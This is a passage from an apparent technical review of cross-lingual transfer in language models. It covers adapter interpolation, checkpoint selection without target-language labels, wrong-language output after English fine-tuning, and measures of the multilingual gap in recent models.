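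*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight paths without a loss of performance are common between models that share the early part of their training. These two models share all of their pretraining, so we would expect source-language performance to hold up along the straight path between them. The more informative finding is that the two models perform equally well in the source language but very differently in the target language.

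The experiment also does not show whether any method could find the better weights from source-language data alone. In the toy example, a model needs only to put less weight on a cue, but the bilingual model may have learned things from its target-language examples that no English sentence could teach, such as the use of a word that the encoder represents badly. The spread between seeds is better evidence. The best of Keung and colleagues' ten runs reached 78.4 per cent in French after fine-tuning on English alone, so at least the gap between that run and the others can be closed without French labels.

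### Adapters in larger models

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, applied a similar method to Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They kept each base model fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Each adapter learned one task in one language from 5,000 examples, and the examples in all languages were translated from the same English source.

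They then moved step by step from the English adapter to the target-language adapter and tested each mixture in the target language. This differs from the earlier experiment in two ways: the far end of the path is a model trained only on the target language, and the researchers do not track English performance. They call two adapters connected if performance does not dip along the path and the English adapter does as well as the target-language one. To measure failures, they use the height of the barrier,

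B = max over α of [(1 − α)M(θ_English) + αM(θ_target) − M(θ(α))],

where M is the score in the target language. If the two adapters score 60 and 70, a straight line between them passes through 65 at the midpoint. If the actual mixture scores 55 there, the barrier is at least 10 points. A path that rises slowly at first and steeply later also has a barrier by this definition, even though performance never dips.

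On inference and question answering, most pairs of adapters were connected. The exceptions were mild. Scores rose towards the target-language adapter in Swahili for inference, and in Thai and Russian for question answering. So an adapter trained on English was usually about as good in the target language as one trained on that language. By the ratio that Turc and colleagues prefer, transfer was close to 100 per cent.

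In mathematics, the English and target-language adapters were mostly not connected. For Llama in Bengali and Qwen in Thai, the two adapters scored similarly, but mixtures of them scored worse. For Qwen in Bengali and Swahili, the English adapter was worse than the target-language one.

The main mathematics experiment includes only these four pairs. The researchers started with 27 pairs, from three models and nine languages, and kept those in which the target-language adapter beat the base model. In the other 23, fine-tuning on the target language made the model worse, by as much as 16.8 points for Gemma in French. No Gemma pair was kept. Excluding these pairs is reasonable, since an adapter that does worse than the base model is a poor standard of comparison, but the contrast between mathematics and the other tasks is therefore based on only two models and three languages.

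A further experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and eight of the nine languages. The results showed the same contrast, but the average barrier in mathematics was only 2.9 points. The test has 250 problems per language, so a score near 37 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. Random noise also tends to increase B, because B is the largest shortfall along the path and cannot be negative. The average barrier of 10.2 points in the four main pairs is harder to attribute to noise.

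### Which part of the network needs repair?

Lee and colleagues then asked where in the network the English mathematics adapters fall short. They relied on the hypothesis that a multilingual model's early layers turn the input into largely language-independent concepts, its middle layers combine these concepts, and its final layers turn the result back into words. They divided each English adapter into thirds and further trained one third on 500 mathematics examples in the target language, with the rest frozen.

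Training either the early or the middle layers was enough to connect most pairs, while training the final layers helped least. Qwen in Swahili improved but never became fully connected. The researchers conclude that the English adapter cannot encode the target language or compose meaning, and that output is not the main problem.

Improving a model by training certain layers does not necessarily show that the fault was in those layers. If the early layers encode Bengali badly, further training could adjust the middle layers to compensate. Training either third alone is sufficient, which suggests that this kind of compensation happens. Lee and colleagues call their reading of the layers suggestive, because the hypothesis comes from pretrained models and may not apply to adapters.

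Next, they tried to supply the two abilities separately, without target-language labels. They trained the early layers on 500 ordinary sentences in the target language, the middle layers on 500 English mathematics examples, or both. These are the accuracies in the target language:

| Further training | Llama, Bengali (%) | Qwen, Bengali (%) | Qwen, Swahili (%) | Qwen, Thai (%) | Average (%) | Average barrier (points) |
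|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 48.8 | 22.8 | 69.6 | 46.8 | 10.2 |
| Early layers, target-language text | 44.0 | 47.6 | 25.6 | 65.2 | 45.6 | 8.6 |
| Middle layers, English mathematics | 45.6 | 57.2 | 21.6 | 66.8 | 47.8 | 8.4 |
| Both | 45.2 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 65.6 | 45.8 | 8.4 |

The researchers conclude that composing meaning matters more, and that English training aimed at the middle layers is a practical way to extend a model to a new language. The accuracies give little support for this. The average gain of 1 point comes entirely from Qwen in Bengali, which improved by 8.4 points, while the other three pairs of model and language got slightly worse. All the adapters used a single seed. The comparison also doesn't include a run that trains every layer on the same English examples, so it can't show that aiming at the middle layers matters.

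A lower barrier is also a poor sign of better transfer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training the early layers reduced the average barrier from 2.9 to 1.4 points, but it also reduced accuracy from 36.7 to 27.6 per cent. The barrier is measured from a line between the two adapters' scores, so it can shrink because the English adapter has become worse.

Measurements of English accuracy along the path are missing, and they are needed to tell whether the English data under-specifies the mathematics adapter. If English accuracy stayed constant while Bengali accuracy changed, English examples could not identify the better adapter, just as they could not identify the better encoder among those of 2022.

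### Choosing with target-language labels

One remedy is to choose checkpoints on a development set in the target language, which agreed with test accuracy 85 to 98 per cent of the time in the table above. Keung and colleagues propose reporting the resulting "oracle" scores alongside the ordinary ones, as an upper limit on what zero-shot transfer can achieve. The model still trains only on English, and the target-language labels serve only to avoid a bad checkpoint. In Thai, for example, choosing checkpoints this way raised the best inference score from 55.3 to 57.3.

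The objection is that a model chosen this way is no longer zero-shot, because nobody could have picked that checkpoint without labelled Thai examples. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) argue in *Free Lunch* that this practice has led the field to overestimate transfer. Some well-known results depend on it, including those in the original XLM-R paper, which used the development sets of all the target languages together. The same researchers add in *One For All & All For One* (2023) that target-language labels improve results more when used for training than when used to choose a checkpoint.

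Wu recommends replacing the oracle score with the mean and variance over several seeds, which show what to expect from a model chosen without target-language labels. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) makes no decisions using the target language. It selects each checkpoint by its loss on source-language data and repeats every experiment with five data splits and starting values.

### Choosing without them

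If source-language accuracy cannot identify the best model, training more candidates and choosing among them on the source language should bring little benefit. Schmidt and colleagues tested this with XLM-R. They fine-tuned it on English with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, three times each, and compared ways of using up to ten of these runs. The table gives average scores in the target languages with ten runs:

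| Method | Inference | Question answering | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run on the English development set | 77.6 | 71.7 | 39.9 |
| Average of the runs' weights | 78.3 | 74.2 | 48.4 |
| Best run on the target development set | 78.4 | 73.9 | 49.9 |

For entity recognition, choosing the run with the best English score out of ten led to slightly worse transfer than choosing a run at random, which scored 41.1. Among the 63 inference runs, the one that transferred best, by about a point, ranked third in English.

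Averaging the weights of all the runs needs no labels and does nearly as well as using target-language labels to choose among them. (The runs share a classifier taken from an earlier run, which makes their weights compatible.) Averaging can remove chance differences between runs, but not a bias they all share. In the toy example, it would bring *a* close to its mean over the runs, which helps if some runs happen to have *a* much too high, but not if English training puts *a* above one half in every run. The large gain in entity recognition also partly reflects a change of subject matter, because the models were trained on Wikipedia and some of the tests use African news.

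Chen and Ritter (2020), in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, instead trained a second, smaller network to predict which model would transfer best. They fine-tuned 240 copies of mBERT on English for each task, with different seeds and settings, and used 120 of them to train the predictor. For a model m and a language l, the predictor computes a score s(m, l) from two inputs: the average of the model's internal vectors as it processes unlabelled text in that language, and a list of numbers that describes the language's grammar. The probability that model i does better than model j is then

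σ(s(m_i, l) − s(m_j, l)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predictor learns from "pivot" languages, for which labelled development data show which model really is better. It then ranks 60 new models for a language that it has not met.

The table shows the average gain in points over choosing the model with the best English score:

| Task | Learned predictor | 100 labelled target sentences | Full target development set |
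|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Question answering | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Relations between entities | 3.3 | −0.5 | 3.6 |
| Roles in events | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Entity recognition | 1.1 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Entity recognition, eight languages absent from pretraining | 4.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The predictor achieves most of the possible gain in the majority of tasks, and usually does better than a choice based on 100 labelled sentences. This is consistent with under-specification, because the predictor uses information that English labels lack: the model's response to target-language text, and examples from other languages of which responses go with good transfer. For text generation, *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) similarly chooses checkpoints by how similar their representations of different languages are.

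The method's weakness is that it needs labelled data in the pivot languages. Chen and Ritter also tried fine-tuning on such data. For tagging, they added the Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German and Spanish development sets to the English training data and tested ten other languages. The average score rose by about 4.5 points, even though they still chose the model by its English accuracy. With English-only fine-tuning, using the predictor had raised the average for the same ten languages by about 0.7 points. Applying the predictor to the models trained on several languages added only another 0.1.

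## What does fine-tuning in one language do to a model's output in others?

A model fine-tuned on English summaries often writes in English when it should summarise a Spanish article in Spanish. Classifying reviews as positive or negative avoids this problem because the labels are the same whatever language the review is in. In *Language-Independent Representations Improve Zero-Shot Summarization*, Solovyev, Liu and Niehues (2024) fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, to summarise English texts. When they gave it Spanish texts, it wrote in Spanish 0.2 per cent of the time.

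A fine-tuned model can produce reasonable content in the wrong language. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* describes how mT5 turned Chinese instructions about giving up alcohol into sensible English advice about speaking to a doctor. Other outputs mix two languages. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (2022) also reports wrong-language summaries and attributes them to forgetting.

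### Why similar representations help one task and harm another

*Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* argues that fine-tuning on one language makes the model represent different languages more alike. This helps with classification, but it removes the information the model needs to write in the right language.

To measure the similarity, the researchers took 512 English sentences and their translations. They averaged the encoder's vectors over the tokens of each sentence, which gives one vector r per sentence, and computed

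(1/n) Σ cos(r(s_i), r(t_i)),

where s_i is an English sentence, t_i is its translation and n is 512. Fine-tuning mT5 on English data raised this average in all three tasks for which they tracked it: tagging, paraphrase detection and summarisation.

Whether it helps for representations to become more similar across languages depends on label overlap, the share of parallel inputs that have the same correct output in both languages. If a model represents a Spanish article and its English translation identically, the decoder receives the same input for both and has to produce the same words. That is fine if the task is to answer "yes" or "no", but if the task is to summarise each article in its own language, at least one of the two summaries will be in the wrong language.

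The researchers then computed the rank correlation between similarity and zero-shot performance in German, Spanish, French and Chinese:

| Task | Label overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Close to 100% | 0.89 |
| Paraphrase detection | 100% | 0.91 |
| Summarisation | 0.13% | −0.33 |
| Title generation | Close to 0 | −0.37 |
| Story completion | Close to 0 | −0.39 |

The correlations have the predicted signs, but the negative ones are much weaker than the positive ones. Similarity also rises steadily during fine-tuning, so anything else that changes with training, including forgetting, would correlate with performance in a similar way.

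### Choosing a checkpoint by similarity

If high similarity harms generation, the checkpoint with the lowest similarity should write best in the target language. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for mT5 fine-tuned on English and tested on WikiLingua, a collection of how-to instructions with summaries. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of word pieces that appears in the same order in the generated summary and a reference summary.

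| Checkpoint chosen by | Spanish | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English development set | 23.5 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Lowest similarity to English | 25.3 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 26.5 |
| Target-language development set | 25.4 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 |

Choosing on English data lowers performance by 3.2 points on average compared with choosing on target-language data, and choosing by similarity lowers it by 0.9. In story completion the losses are 4.9 and 0.6 points. Choosing by similarity requires translated sentences, but no labelled examples of the task in the target language.

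This result is useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Similarity rises during fine-tuning, so picking the checkpoint with the lowest similarity will tend to pick an early one, which has also had less time to forget. Comparing this method with simply stopping early would help to separate the effect of low similarity from that of less forgetting.

### Two rules that agree in English

The researchers also fine-tuned models on two source languages, keeping the total number of examples the same. Replacing some of the English data with Chinese improved WikiLingua scores in 13 of 15 other languages. In title generation, a model fine-tuned only on German mostly wrote German titles for French texts. A language detector's average confidence that the titles were in French was 20.5 per cent. This rose to 88.2 per cent when the training data also included Chinese, although neither model had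 trained on French titles.

The paper's explanation is that a second language stops similarity from rising too far. A simpler explanation is that English training data under-specifies the task. Every English example fits both "write the summary in English" and "write the summary in the language of the text", but examples in a second language contradict the first rule.

Solovyev and colleagues found that mBART summarised Gujarati texts in Gujarati 13.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on English alone, and 99.6 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on English, Spanish and Russian. The fine-tuning data contained no Gujarati summaries in either case.

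Writing in the right language doesn't guarantee better text, however. Adding English to the German title data raised the detector's confidence that the titles were in French from 20.5 to 76.2 per cent, but their ROUGE-L score fell from 23.9 to 22.3.

### Does the model lose track of the language?

Solovyev and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes information about the input language from the encoder's output. They trained a small classifier to identify the language from the fine-tuned encoder's vectors, and it succeeded almost perfectly. Two sets of vectors can be similar on average and still differ consistently in a few directions, which is enough for a classifier to tell them apart. So in mBART, at least, the language information survives fine-tuning, and the problem is that the decoder doesn't use it.

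Smaller changes to the weights also do less damage to output in other languages. In *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned mT5 and mBART on English with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At larger rates, the models learned the task in English but then answered in English whatever the input language. Lowering the rate almost eliminated the problem. English scores were usually slightly higher at larger rates, so a developer who tuned the rate on English data would tend to choose one that fails in other languages.

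The learning rate can't fully explain why models generate text in the wrong language. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* used a rate close to the one Chirkova and Nikoulina settled on and still reports wrong-language output, though differences in the data make the two studies hard to compare.

One might still hope to improve transfer by removing language information on purpose. Solovyev and colleagues tried this with mBART as it learned to summarise English, Spanish and Russian texts, each in its own language. They trained the encoder so that a classifier of its output could do no better than assign every language the same probability. They then asked for summaries in either the language of the text or another one:

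| Text and summary | Ordinary fine-tuning (ROUGE-L) | Language information reduced (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text, English summary | 2.2 | 27.2 |
| Turkish text, English summary | 4.6 | 26.6 |
| English text, Turkish summary | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Turkish text, Turkish summary | 18.0 | 3.2 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are very large. Removing language information helps when the summary has to be in English, because the language of the text is a distraction. When the summary has to be in Turkish, which the fine-tuning data did not include, removal either does not help or destroys an ability the model had. So a method that makes representations less dependent on language may suit a classifier but not a chatbot, and a developer has to know the output language before deciding how much language information to remove.

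### The last layers of larger models

Large language models have no separate encoder, but researchers can trace the choice of language through their layers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters whose instruction tuning was mainly in English. They converted the internal vectors at each layer into the tokens the model favoured there. In the early and middle layers these were mostly English, whether or not the answer came out in the right language. Tokens of the target language overtook the English ones in the last few layers only when the answer came out in the right language.

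Correcting a single token can keep the rest of an answer in the right language. The model wrote every line in the right language in 36.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 96.8 per cent for a version with multilingual instruction tuning. When the researchers replaced only the first wrong-language token with the token the multilingual version would have chosen, the model's figure rose to 68.9 per cent.

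When a model's most probable next token is in the wrong language, a token in the right language is usually among the next few. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at the points where it might switch language. The most probable token was in the wrong language 57 per cent of the time, but at least one of the top three was in the right language 99 per cent of the time.

*LinguaMap* (2026) got its best control over the output language by fine-tuning only the last layer of one model and the last two of another. In mathematics, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that retraining the final layers of an English adapter helped least. The answers in their tests were numbers, which look much the same in every language.

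### More English training, worse results elsewhere

English-only training can also harm classification, where languages share the same labels and similar representations should help. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets on hate speech and other harmful content. The average score on English tests rose from 50.4 to 70.3.

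They then compared three versions in other languages: the untuned model, the fully trained one, and one trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset. There were three kinds of test:

- On classification, full training lowered performance below that of the untuned model, while the small training set kept it competitive.
- On HateCheck, a set of short tests that each isolate one kind of hateful or harmless statement, full training again did worse than no training. The small set generally did better.
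- On rewriting toxic sentences in neutral language, both trained versions beat the untuned model, and the small set brought a substantial improvement.

The fully trained model did especially badly on slurs, as one would expect if it had learned which English words are slurs, since that knowledge helps little in Hindi. It did worst overall in Arabic and Hindi, which Edman and colleagues attribute to those languages' scripts. It did better in Chinese, possibly because it had seen more Chinese in pretraining. On harmless statements it was nearly perfect in every language. The researchers suggest this is because it is more familiar with non-toxic text, but a model that answers "no" whenever it fails to recognise hateful content would also get these statements right.

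The rewriting result is harder to interpret because the untuned model often translated the sentence into English without being asked, which lowered its score. The English instructions used in every test may have encouraged this. English-only tuning improved rewriting in other languages, the opposite of its effect on mBART. This is probably because a neutral version of a sentence repeats much of the original, so even English examples teach the model to stay close to the input's wording.

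The benefit of training on a little English rather than a lot may come partly from a more even mixture of data. One dataset supplies about a quarter of the full training set, while the small set draws almost equally on all the datasets. Edman and colleagues also say that their prompts for the untuned model were not the best possible. With better prompts, the harm from full training might look larger. They did not train on several languages, but they expect that doing so would help.

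### Wrong-language output in current models

Among the leading models of 2024, wrong-language output had become rare in ordinary use. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call the problem language confusion and count an answer as correct only if every line is in the desired language. They tested 15 languages:

| Model | Answer in the language of the prompt (% correct) | English prompt that asks for another language (% correct) |
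|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

The sharp improvement between two versions of Llama released only months apart suggests that developers can largely fix the problem by training for it. Later studies show that the problem persists in some models and returns after further tuning.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained Llama models to prefer refusals over harmful answers. After the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only on English examples, the share of its answers in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The share for the 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to 100 per cent. The smaller model was already unreliable before this training, answering only 74 per cent of Slovak questions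 in Slovak. It also answered in the language of the question less often after training on all 12 languages, so English-only training can't be the only cause.

Fine-tuning a model in one language can make it answer in another. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) used English data to make models forget selected information. Qwen2 then gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, while Llama 2 did not switch languages in this way. Fine-tuning may weaken a model's control over its output language, so that it reverts to a language that dominated its earlier training.

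A model can use the wrong script as well as the wrong language. In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that run voice assistants, Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in the Latin alphabet in 43 of 60 Hindi conversations. A Hindi speech synthesiser can't pronounce such text properly.

The largest recent failures are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight open models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to think and answer in the language of the problem. On the hardest problems, four of the five reasoning models answered in the right language less than 90 per cent of the time in at least six languages. The fifth, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, stayed above 90 per cent in all eight, although it ignored the instruction about thinking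 and never reasoned in Arabic on the Arabic problems. The three models without reasoning training nearly always answered in the right language. The study did not vary the language of the training data, so it can't show how much English-heavy fine-tuning contributes to these failures.

Some failures appear only on harder problems. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters answered 98.1 per cent of the easiest Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 0.5 per cent of those one level up. In Swahili, the share of answers in the right language fell from 85.3 to 1.6 per cent between the same two levels, while accuracy rose from 4.5 to 35.7 per cent. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems when it switches to a language it handles better. A benchmark that scores only the final number would show an improvement in Swahili and would not detect that the model had almost stopped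 answering in Swahili.

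## How large is the gap in current models, and what kind of error causes it?

By 2026, the best language models could solve grade-school mathematics problems almost equally well in English and ten other languages. Outside English, they were still worse at recalling obscure facts and at completing long tasks with software tools. Researchers disagree about why models recall a fact less reliably when asked in a different language from the one they learned it in. Some think a model that learned a fact in Hindi often can't retrieve it when asked in Hebrew. Others think the model can retrieve the fact but answers less consistently, so any single answer is more likely to be wrong.

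### Errors in the tests

Some of the gaps reported for recent models came from faulty tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a standard set of 250 grade-school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6 per cent in English and 80.0 per cent in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much text online.

More than half of the gap came from an error in the program that extracts the answers. The program treated a dot as a decimal point, so "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French, counted as 2. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. A similar fix, mainly for Bengali numerals, raised the Bengali score of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B from 45.2 to 86.4 per cent.

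Most of the remaining gap came from mistakes in the questions. In German, for example, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and a question about girls who are not in the scouts was missing the word "not". With both kinds of error corrected, GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent in English and 98.4 in French, a difference of three problems.

The corrected test may understate the gap for strong models. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the problems that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini retranslate each of these, then repeated the process or reworded the English original until models could solve it. This could have made problems easier that were correctly translated but hard to understand in Bengali. Weaker models still have large gaps on the corrected test. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scores 99.6 per cent in English and 81.2 in Swahili.

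### Why accuracy and the gap both mislead

Even with a sound test, it is hard to say whether one model transfers better than another. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compares twenty models, some of them the same model with different settings, on three benchmarks. MGSMv2 is the corrected mathematics test. MMLU-ProX-Lite has 588 academic multiple-choice questions in each of 29 languages. The third, from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), tests facts found in only one language's Wikipedia.

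On each benchmark, the models' target accuracy rises almost linearly with their source accuracy (R² above 0.94), so higher target accuracy may only mean that a model is better in general. GPT-OSS 120B gets 25.4 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions right in the target languages, compared with 18.0 per cent for the 20B version. But on questions that are equally hard for both models in the source language, they do about equally well in the target languages.

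The cross-lingual gap can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that knows nothing in any language has no gap. The Gemma 3 models show this on MMLU-ProX-Lite:

| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy (%) | 16.9 | 45.8 |
| Average accuracy in other languages (%) | 14.2 | 39.4 |
| Gap (points) | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Hardness-adjusted score | 58.4 | 77.2 |

The larger model transfers worse when judged by the gap, but much better when judged by the measure in the last row, which Bajpai and colleagues propose as a replacement for the gap.

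To compute this hardness-adjusted transfer score, they ask each question ten times in each language. Let s_i be the share of correct answers to question i in the source language and t_i the average share in the target languages. They then fit a straight line through the origin, t = ms, whose slope is

m = Σ s_i t_i / Σ s_i².

The score is 100 × m. They derive it from the more general formula

2 ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] ds,

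which gives equal weight to every level of difficulty in the source language, where S and T are the shares of correct answers in the source and target languages. If E[T | S = s] is the line ms, the integral is m/2 and the formula gives m. A score of 77 means that a question the model always gets right in English is right about 77 per cent of the time in other languages, and a question it gets right half the time in English is right about 39 per cent of the time.

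Dividing target accuracy by English accuracy gives 84 per cent for the small Gemma model and 86 for the large one, which suggests almost no progress. This ratio probably differs from the hardness-adjusted score because of guessing. With ten options, a guess is right about one time in ten in any language. Such guesses make up much of the small model's accuracy, and they raise its ratio without showing transfer. The hardness-adjusted score compares the languages question by question, so a lucky answer in English that is wrong elsewhere lowers it. The small model's score of 58 therefore reflects guessing as well as poor transfer. Estimating s_i from only ten attempts is imprecise, which also lowers the slope. With perfect transfer and values of S spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score would be about 95.

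Goldman and colleagues had used a different measure, the transfer score. It is the share of target-language answers that are correct among questions answered correctly in the source language:

E[S·T] / E[S].

Suppose that transfer is perfect, so T = S for every question, and that S is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The transfer score is then

∫₀¹ s² ds / ∫₀¹ s ds = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

A third of the knowledge seems to be lost between languages, although the model is equally good in both. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in each language, a correct answer in the source language will be matched by a correct answer in the target language only half the time. The transfer score therefore rises when a model becomes more reliable overall. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score on ECLeKTic rose from 66 to 78, while the hardness-adjusted score rose only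 from 81.7 to 84.6.

### Mathematics, academic questions and facts

The table gives the gap in points, followed by the hardness-adjusted score, for five of the twenty models:

| Model | MGSMv2 | MMLU-ProX-Lite | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4; 99.6 | −1.4; 98.8 | 8.0; 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.0; 97.3 | 5.8; 89.3 | 10.3; 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.6; 97.4 | 6.6; 90.6 | 2.4; 82.2 |
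| Gemma 4 31B | 1.4; 98.4 | 4.8; 84.7 | 5.5; 68.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 9.8; 89.8 | 10.5; 74.8 | 2.8; 65.9 |

The gap is nearly closed in mathematics. On the academic questions, Gemini 3 Flash does slightly better in other languages than in English. Facts have the lowest scores in every row. Larger models do not necessarily transfer facts better, since Gemma 3 scores 64.1 with 12 billion parameters and 63.8 with 27 billion.

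Bajpai and colleagues also compared older models with those whose training data extend to January 2025 or later. The median score rose from 90 to 97 on MGSMv2 and from 75 to 93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, but they found no such separation on ECLeKTic. Their procedure moved a newer model into the older group if it fitted the older models' line better. It moved five of the twelve newer models on MMLU-ProX-Lite, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the 93 is the median for only the newer models that had improved most clearly.

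They also ran a simpler comparison, which split the models strictly by date and scored them on held-out data:

| Benchmark | Median score, older models | Median score, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MGSMv2 | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 73.2 | 88.4 |
| ECLeKTic | 65.2 | 75.0 |

Scores on facts improve by about ten points here, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two groups do not overlap, so the paper's claim that progress on ECLeKTic has "stalled" is too strong. Some of the improvement on all three tests could also come from newer models having trained on the test questions.

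A difference in script between the source and target languages substantially lowers scores only on factual recall. The hardness-adjusted score on ECLeKTic, averaged over all the models, is 79.1 when the two languages share a script and 61.7 when they don't. The corresponding averages are 89.6 and 89.1 on MGSMv2, and 79.0 and 80.9 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact requires the model to match a name across languages, whereas the other two tests depend on concepts and reasoning.

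### Reading and longer tasks

A model may also understand a text less well in another language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) measured this by changing only the language of the passage. Five models read 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, including Icelandic, Amharic and Fon. The questions and answers were always in English. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in many languages that have few other parallel texts.

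The researchers scored answers to the harder questions by how many words they shared with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.456 when the text was in English and 0.077 lower, or about 17 per cent, across the 16 languages. Languages with fewer digital resources tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of −0.59), but neither script nor the number of tokens per word had a conclusive effect.

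The gap for Portuguese, a well-resourced language, was already 0.061, about four fifths of the average gap. The scoring method may explain part of this. The reference answers are in English, and a model wrote the main set of questions and answers from the English articles. A model given the English version can repeat its wording, but one given the Portuguese version has to translate and may choose a synonym. The gap was largest for questions that required extracting or reorganising information, which fits this explanation. Some loss of quality seems real, because human judges comparing pairs of answers preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 61.6 per cent of the cases where they had a preference.

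Larger gaps appear when models work as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated such tasks into ten languages and gave seven agents three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7 per cent of the tasks at least once in English and 73.6 per cent in the other languages. Across the agents, the gap ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen 3.6 model.

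The tasks were machine-translated, so the researchers also looked for the cause of each of Claude's failures. They attribute 55 per cent of its gap to the model, 35 per cent to bad translations and 10 per cent to mistakes in the automatic checking. In one task, the "titles" of calendar events were mistranslated as job titles in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Human reviewers checked 140 of these attributions and agreed with 91 per cent.

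The paper also reports that the gap does not close as models grow. In the Qwen 3.5 family, it widens from 8.1 points for the smallest model tested to 12.7 for the largest. But the largest model is also much better in English. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy in the other languages is about 55 per cent of English accuracy for the smallest model and 60 per cent for the largest. This is the problem that Bajpai and colleagues describe, and the wider gap is not evidence of worse transfer.

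### The case for a knowledge barrier

In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) argue that models have trouble using a fact in any language but the one they learned it in. They call this a knowledge barrier. An ordinary translated test can't show it, because the model may have learned the same fact separately in French and in English. The researchers therefore mixed languages within each multiple-choice question, such as a question in German with options in English, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8 per cent in English to 68.6 per cent on the mixed-language questions.

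Part of this drop evidently comes instead from the models' tendency to avoid an option in a different language from the rest, which lowers the score even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Accuracy fell the most when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and was higher than on the English original when only one wrong option was in a foreign language.

Chua and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because they fine-tuned models on English text about invented writers, who could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. When asked about these writers in several languages, the models still did best in English. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect is only weak evidence about the gap in current models.

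ECLeKTic tests knowledge from pretraining. One of its questions asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article in the German Wikipedia but not in those of the other 11 languages the benchmark covers. Goldman and colleagues had Gemini write questions from such articles, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages. The design reasonably assumes that a topic without an article in a language is also rare in the rest of that language's training text, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check this.

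To find out what goes wrong, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help:

| Added to the question | Correct in both languages (%) | Correct in the target, if correct in the source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| The title of the source article | 47.4 | 75.8 |
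| The source text itself | 94.3 | 96.0 |

They conclude that the model has difficulty retrieving facts across languages rather than processing them. The last column supports this better than the middle one, since supplying the text also helps with facts that the model doesn't know in any language. The article title results are also evidence against a complete barrier, because the model could recall some of the missing facts once it had the right cue.

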